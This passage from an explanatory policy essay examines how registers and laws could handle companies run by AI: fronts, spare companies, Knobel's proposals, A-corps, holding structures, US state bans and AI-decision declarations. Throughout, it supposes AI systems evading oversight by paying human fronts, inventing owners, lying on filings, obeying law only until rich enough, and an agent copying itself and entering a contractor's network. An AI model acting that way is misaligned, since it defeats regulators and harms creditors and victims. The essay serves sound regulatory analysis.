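If Companies House removed each of the AI's companies after 50 days, the AI would need about seven replacements a year, which would cost £700 in registration fees. Each new company would also need a director with a verified identity. In the earlier example, Leo wanted at least £5,000 to act as a front, and seven new fronts at that price would cost £35,000. Disqualifying Leo would cost the AI more than a £2,000 penalty, because it could not lawfully use him again and would have to find another front. Each new company would also need a bank account, and the bank might ask why a business with no history was taking over Larch's customers.

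Human directors already escape a company's debts by liquidating it and continuing the same business through a new one, which Companies House calls "phoenixism". This is easier for an online business than for a shop. If Andon Market's company were liquidated, its replacement would have to persuade the landlord to sign a new lease, while an online store might only have to change the company name on its website.

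An AI could also set up spare companies before losing its current one. Five would cost £500 to form and £250 a year in confirmation statement fees. If each had a different director and address, Companies House might have to find and remove them one at a time.

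## Proposed rules aimed at companies run by AI

Closing companies one at a time does little to stop an AI that keeps spare ones, so most proposed rules for AI-run companies would apply earlier, when a company is formed or gets a new owner.

### A human in every company

In ACAMS Today, Knobel proposes that every company have at least one human whom the law can hold liable. That person would appear before an official, for example at a police station or a bank, when the company forms and again whenever its ownership changes. Without the check on ownership changes, an AI could buy a shelf company. Knobel would suspend remote company formation until there is a reliable way to tell real videos from generated ones. A country could also require the human to live there, or ask a licensed professional to confirm that a human is present.

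The rule would work best against invented owners, because a made-up person can't appear at a police station. It would also prohibit two companies from owning each other with no human owner. But the founder of a zero-member LLC could pass the check at formation and then leave, and no new owner would arrive to be checked. To catch this, the state would have to ask regularly whether the company still had a human owner.

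Leo, the paid front, would pass both checks with his own passport. Knobel would address this by making the required human liable, even if no other human was involved. Larch, the AI-run company in the earlier example, owed a customer £50,000 and had only £8,000. If the law made Leo pay the remaining £42,000, he would probably want far more than £5,000 to take the job. But the AI could look for someone with no savings, who would have less to lose and might accept a lower fee. The customer could then sue that person but would not be able to recover the money.

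An owner like Dana, who delegates to an AI, could comply by appearing in person. The register still wouldn't mention her AI, but a court would know whom to summon.

Knobel expects little red tape for a founder who lives in the country. Staffing also looks manageable for the UK. If an official had spent 15 minutes on each of the 192,287 companies formed between April and June 2026, the checks would have taken about 48,000 hours, the work of roughly 106 full-time staff over those three months. Checking changes of ownership would add to this work, and listed companies would need an exemption because their shares change hands all day.

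Requiring a local human would burden founders abroad the most. Many would hire a nominee, so the rule could increase demand for people who make ownership hard to trace. EU countries would also have to change EU law, because a directive requires them to let people form private limited companies remotely.

### Naming whoever benefits

Knobel's other proposal, for the Tax Justice Network, is to count anyone who benefits financially from an AI-run company as a beneficial owner. People who set up such companies will probably want the money even if they give up control. Colombia's definition already includes people who benefit from a company, for example through the right to receive dividends, even if they have no say in its decisions.

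The idea has some precedent in US and EU lawmaking. LoPucki quotes a 2017 US bill that would have covered people who receive "substantial economic benefits" from a company, but the Act Congress eventually passed relies on ownership and control. The EU counts a right to a share of the profits as an ownership interest, but normally only if the share is at least 25 percent.

A benefit test would identify a founder who left an LLC to avoid liability but still collected its profits. It might also identify a human behind Leo, if that person received the money. It would not identify anyone behind an AI that reinvested all its earnings in its own growth.

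Deciding which benefits count is difficult. Read literally, Knobel's proposal covers anyone who gains "in some way", which could include the company's landlord, the firm that rents it the AI, and Leo. A workable law would have to exclude ordinary wages and bills, but a founder could then take the profits as a consulting fee, like the "technical services" payments in Knobel's Chinese example.

Knobel accepts that registries might need details of a company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments. Requiring these records from every small business would be burdensome and would strengthen the privacy objections that closed the EU's public registers. It might be more reasonable to request them only when a company can't name an owner in the usual way.

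### A company designed for AI to run

*How to Count AIs* addresses a different problem, which is that it may be impossible to tell which AI caused a particular harm. In the paper's opening example, someone lets an AI app speed up a home internet connection. The app makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one or more of these systems had used a defense contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and none of the others reports having approved the connection.

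The paper proposes a new kind of company, the Algorithmic Corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AI runs. It would work like this:

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses that they own it. A later change of owner takes effect only when the public record shows it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key for signing the company's actions. A public registry holds a matching key that lets others check the signatures.
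3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions. One agent might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100.
4. When an agent tries to buy something, the seller checks its signature and permission against the registry. A purchase outside the permission fails.

An investigator could trace each signed action to the A-corp and then to its owner without having to decide whether the 17 copies were one AI or 17. The A-corp would be responsible for everything signed with its keys, even if one of its agents had exceeded its role.

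The proposed legal form would fill the main gap in current registers for owners who delegate control to an AI, because it would show that an AI runs the company. In return, the owner would get limited liability. The AI would get a lawful way to hold money and buy computing power, which it needs for almost any goal. The paper predicts that AI managers would protect these resources by avoiding crimes and breaches of contract that could cost the company money. This prediction assumes only that the AI acts to further its goals, not that it feels fear.

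The paper concedes that voluntary use would not be enough. A pedestrian cannot check the credentials of an AI-driven vehicle before it hits them, and a money launderer may prefer not to check an AI agent's credentials. The law would eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when they do anything economically significant, and would require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A lighter version would apply only in fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. A founder who used no AI agents would not have to register anything new, but might have to verify customers that were AI agents.

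This duty would not apply to humans acting for themselves, so an AI that posed as a human would escape it unless the business noticed. An AI could also run an ordinary company through Leo, or hire him to own an A-corp. The proposal therefore helps most with owners who are willing to be open. It would prohibit companies with no human owner, but it would need the same checks as any other register to catch fronts and false identities.

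Another objection is that an AI might obey the law only until it had enough money to stop. The paper argues that registered wealth is easier to monitor and confiscate than hidden wealth, and that other A-corps would want to defend a legal order they profit from. It responds to the fear that A-corps would end up owning much of the economy by saying that governments could tax them and that humans would still have the vote. But voting is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because LoPucki notes that US companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections, so A-corps could try to influence the voters who were supposed to restrain them.

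### A human-controlled holding company

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, tries to get similar results from existing company law. In this proposal, an AI runs the daily business of an operating company. A holding company, controlled by a natural person, owns the operating company, serves as its director, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. The operating company reports publicly every quarter and has an outside audit every year. Certain events, such as a crime or a security breach, automatically suspend the AI's powers.

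The structure needs no new legislation, and Brensing describes a pilot under development in Cyprus. Cyprus and Malta appealed partly because they let companies serve as directors. Knobel lists corporate directors among the ways secretive owners hide, so the structure depends on an honest register entry for the person at the top.

Critics of legal personality for AI fear that it would shield humans from liability. Brensing responds that the holding company bears ultimate liability. But the holding company has limited liability too, so a victim could normally collect only from its assets, unless a court held the person behind it responsible. Knobel's proposal to make a human liable would give victims more recourse.

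The structure suits an owner who delegates to an AI and wants to show good faith, but nobody hiding behind a front would choose it. The expense of a second company and regular audits might also deter ordinary founders. Brensing's design also commits half of net profits to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy. Without the audits and the profit commitment, the structure is close to an ordinary parent and subsidiary, and Andon Labs could achieve much of it by moving its AI-run shop into a separate company.

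### State bans on AI owners and managers

Some US lawmakers would rather keep AI out of these roles. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts twelve states that have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or do something related. Four of those states have passed one.

| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
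| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI legal personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Bars AI from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager | In a House committee |
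| Missouri | Similar to Ohio | Bills introduced in 2025 and 2026, not enacted |
| Wisconsin | Similar to Ohio | Introduced, not enacted |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports the Oklahoma vote and lists the Ohio and Missouri bills as still pending in June. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes a similar bill in Wisconsin.

The four enacted laws do little about AI-run companies. An AI doesn't have to be a legal person to run a company, because the company already is one. Tennessee's sponsors were worried about companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But according to FastDemocracy's summary, the enacted law only clarifies what "person" means. A company can still name a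 human chief executive and let software make the decisions. *How to Count AIs* points out that Tennessee also has a statute recognizing organizations governed by a "consensus algorithm".

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a legal entity and would make any such appointment void. The Missouri House of Representatives summarizes a 2026 bill with nearly the same wording. A companion proposal in the Missouri Senate would also stop AI from holding title to property, according to *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026).

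Suppose Dana appointed an AI agent as manager of an Ohio LLC. The appointment would have no legal effect under the bill, but the bill sets no fine for making it. Dana could name herself manager and keep approving whatever the AI suggested.

The bill has a more serious gap for companies with no human owner. It attributes an AI's assets to the "person" responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and holds the AI's "owner" or user responsible for harm. Both terms include companies, so if an LLC without members owned the AI that ran it, the LLC itself could be the responsible party. The bill does let victims pursue a parent company or key stakeholder that used a corporate structure to avoid liability for harm from AI, but someone would first have to identify that company or stakeholder.

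Breaches would also be hard to find, because the bill does not require companies to report who or what manages them. Meeker (2025) told legislators in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* that the bill would have no direct fiscal effect on the state, which suggests that nobody was planning to pay for inspectors. AI owners and developers would have to notify the authorities of incidents involving death, serious injury or major property damage. Other breaches might be discovered only through a lawsuit, an employee or the company's own publicity. Aineko LLC, the Ohio-registered company that the agent Manfred reportedly formed, is publicly known because Manfred's developers announced it.

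Ownership data would not help much with Dana's LLC, since even a complete register would only name Dana. The data would be more useful against a company with no human owner, because the missing entry could prompt an investigation. But US companies no longer file federal ownership reports, so investigators can't use those reports to spot a missing owner.

### Asking companies whether an AI decides

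A registrar could add a question to the annual filing, such as "Does an AI system make any of these decisions without a human's approval?", followed by a short list based on FinCEN's important decisions, like approving the budget or signing significant contracts. Without the list, owners who used AI to set prices or sort job applications wouldn't know what to answer. A company that said yes could also name someone who can overrule the AI or turn it off.

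For an ordinary founder, this would take a minute. It would also require the company to report a handover of the business to an AI, which current ownership rules do not.

Owners who delegate to an AI and have nothing to hide would mostly answer truthfully. Andon Market, for example, already advertises its AI. A human front who knew about the AI would probably lie. If Leo believed he was in charge, he would say no in good faith. An AI that had invented its owner would have little reason to admit it was in control.

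The yes answers would therefore be a poor list of suspects. Suppose that in a register of 5 million companies, 100,000 answered yes, while 500 others, secretly run by an AI, answered no. An investigator who checked every yes would find none of the 500.

The question would be more useful once investigators had another reason to look at a company. It would also restore LoPucki's forced choice for a front who really holds the shares and knows about the AI. He can truthfully name himself as owner, but he would have to either admit that an AI makes the decisions or make a specific false statement that prosecutors could try to prove.

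The declaration would work badly alongside a ban like Ohio's. If it were illegal for an AI to manage a company, truthfully answering yes could mean admitting to breaking the law, and even Dana might answer no. A state that wants honest declarations probably has to let companies make them without punishment.

### Whether such rules can pass and last

LoPucki thought governments would need to make four changes to prevent or control algorithmic entities, and doubted that they would manage it in time.

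| Change | Obstacle LoPucki expected | What has happened since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Require safety features in advanced AI and verify them | Military rivalry and fear of slowing innovation | California requires leading developers to assess and reduce the risk that a model evades control |
| Ban algorithmic control of companies | Competition to sell incorporations | Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, while Delaware has a draft that would allow it openly |
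| Make all companies reveal their beneficial owners | Founders can go where nobody asks | US law passed in 2021, but most companies are now exempt; EU registers exist, with restricted access |
| Trace money across borders automatically and in real time | Countries would have to change treaties | No comparable system appears to exist |

The main reason for doubt was that governments compete for incorporations. They earn fees from the companies they register, so a state that restricted who could control a company would lose registrations, and the founders it wanted to stop would register elsewhere. Bayern had assumed that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked algorithmic control. LoPucki considered this impossible while the competition continued.

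The history of US ownership disclosure only partly supports LoPucki's argument. LoPucki's article cites a forecast that gave an earlier disclosure bill a 1 percent chance of passing, but Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act less than three years after it appeared. A federal rule avoids competition between states, because a founder can't escape it by registering the company in Nevada instead of Delaware.

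Competition also doesn't explain the rule's later collapse very well. The Treasury justified the exemptions mainly by the burden on small businesses. Delaware, which LoPucki reports had opposed an earlier disclosure bill as costly, is now among the states suing to restore reporting. Delaware risks less by joining a lawsuit over a national rule than by imposing its own, but a state that only wanted to sell anonymity would not sue to restore reporting at all. LoPucki seems to have been too pessimistic about whether a disclosure law could pass, and to have paid too little attention to whether a later administration would keep it.

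The doubt is more justified for bans on AI control. According to Brensing, no jurisdiction has passed a law specifically against algorithms forming companies. Wyoming and Tennessee have instead created legal forms for organizations that run partly on code, and Delaware may create one for companies managed by AI. If Ohio passed its bill, a founder could form a Delaware company and trade in Ohio. The bill's text covers "any corporation", but a court might rule that only Delaware can decide who may manage a Delaware company.

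Companies would find it harder to avoid rules about transactions by incorporating in another state. If Ohio required its banks and landlords to check the credentials of any AI agent they dealt with, as *How to Count AIs* proposes, a Delaware company's agent would need credentials to rent a shop in Columbus. Ohio could do this without deciding who may manage the company and without any change to Delaware law.
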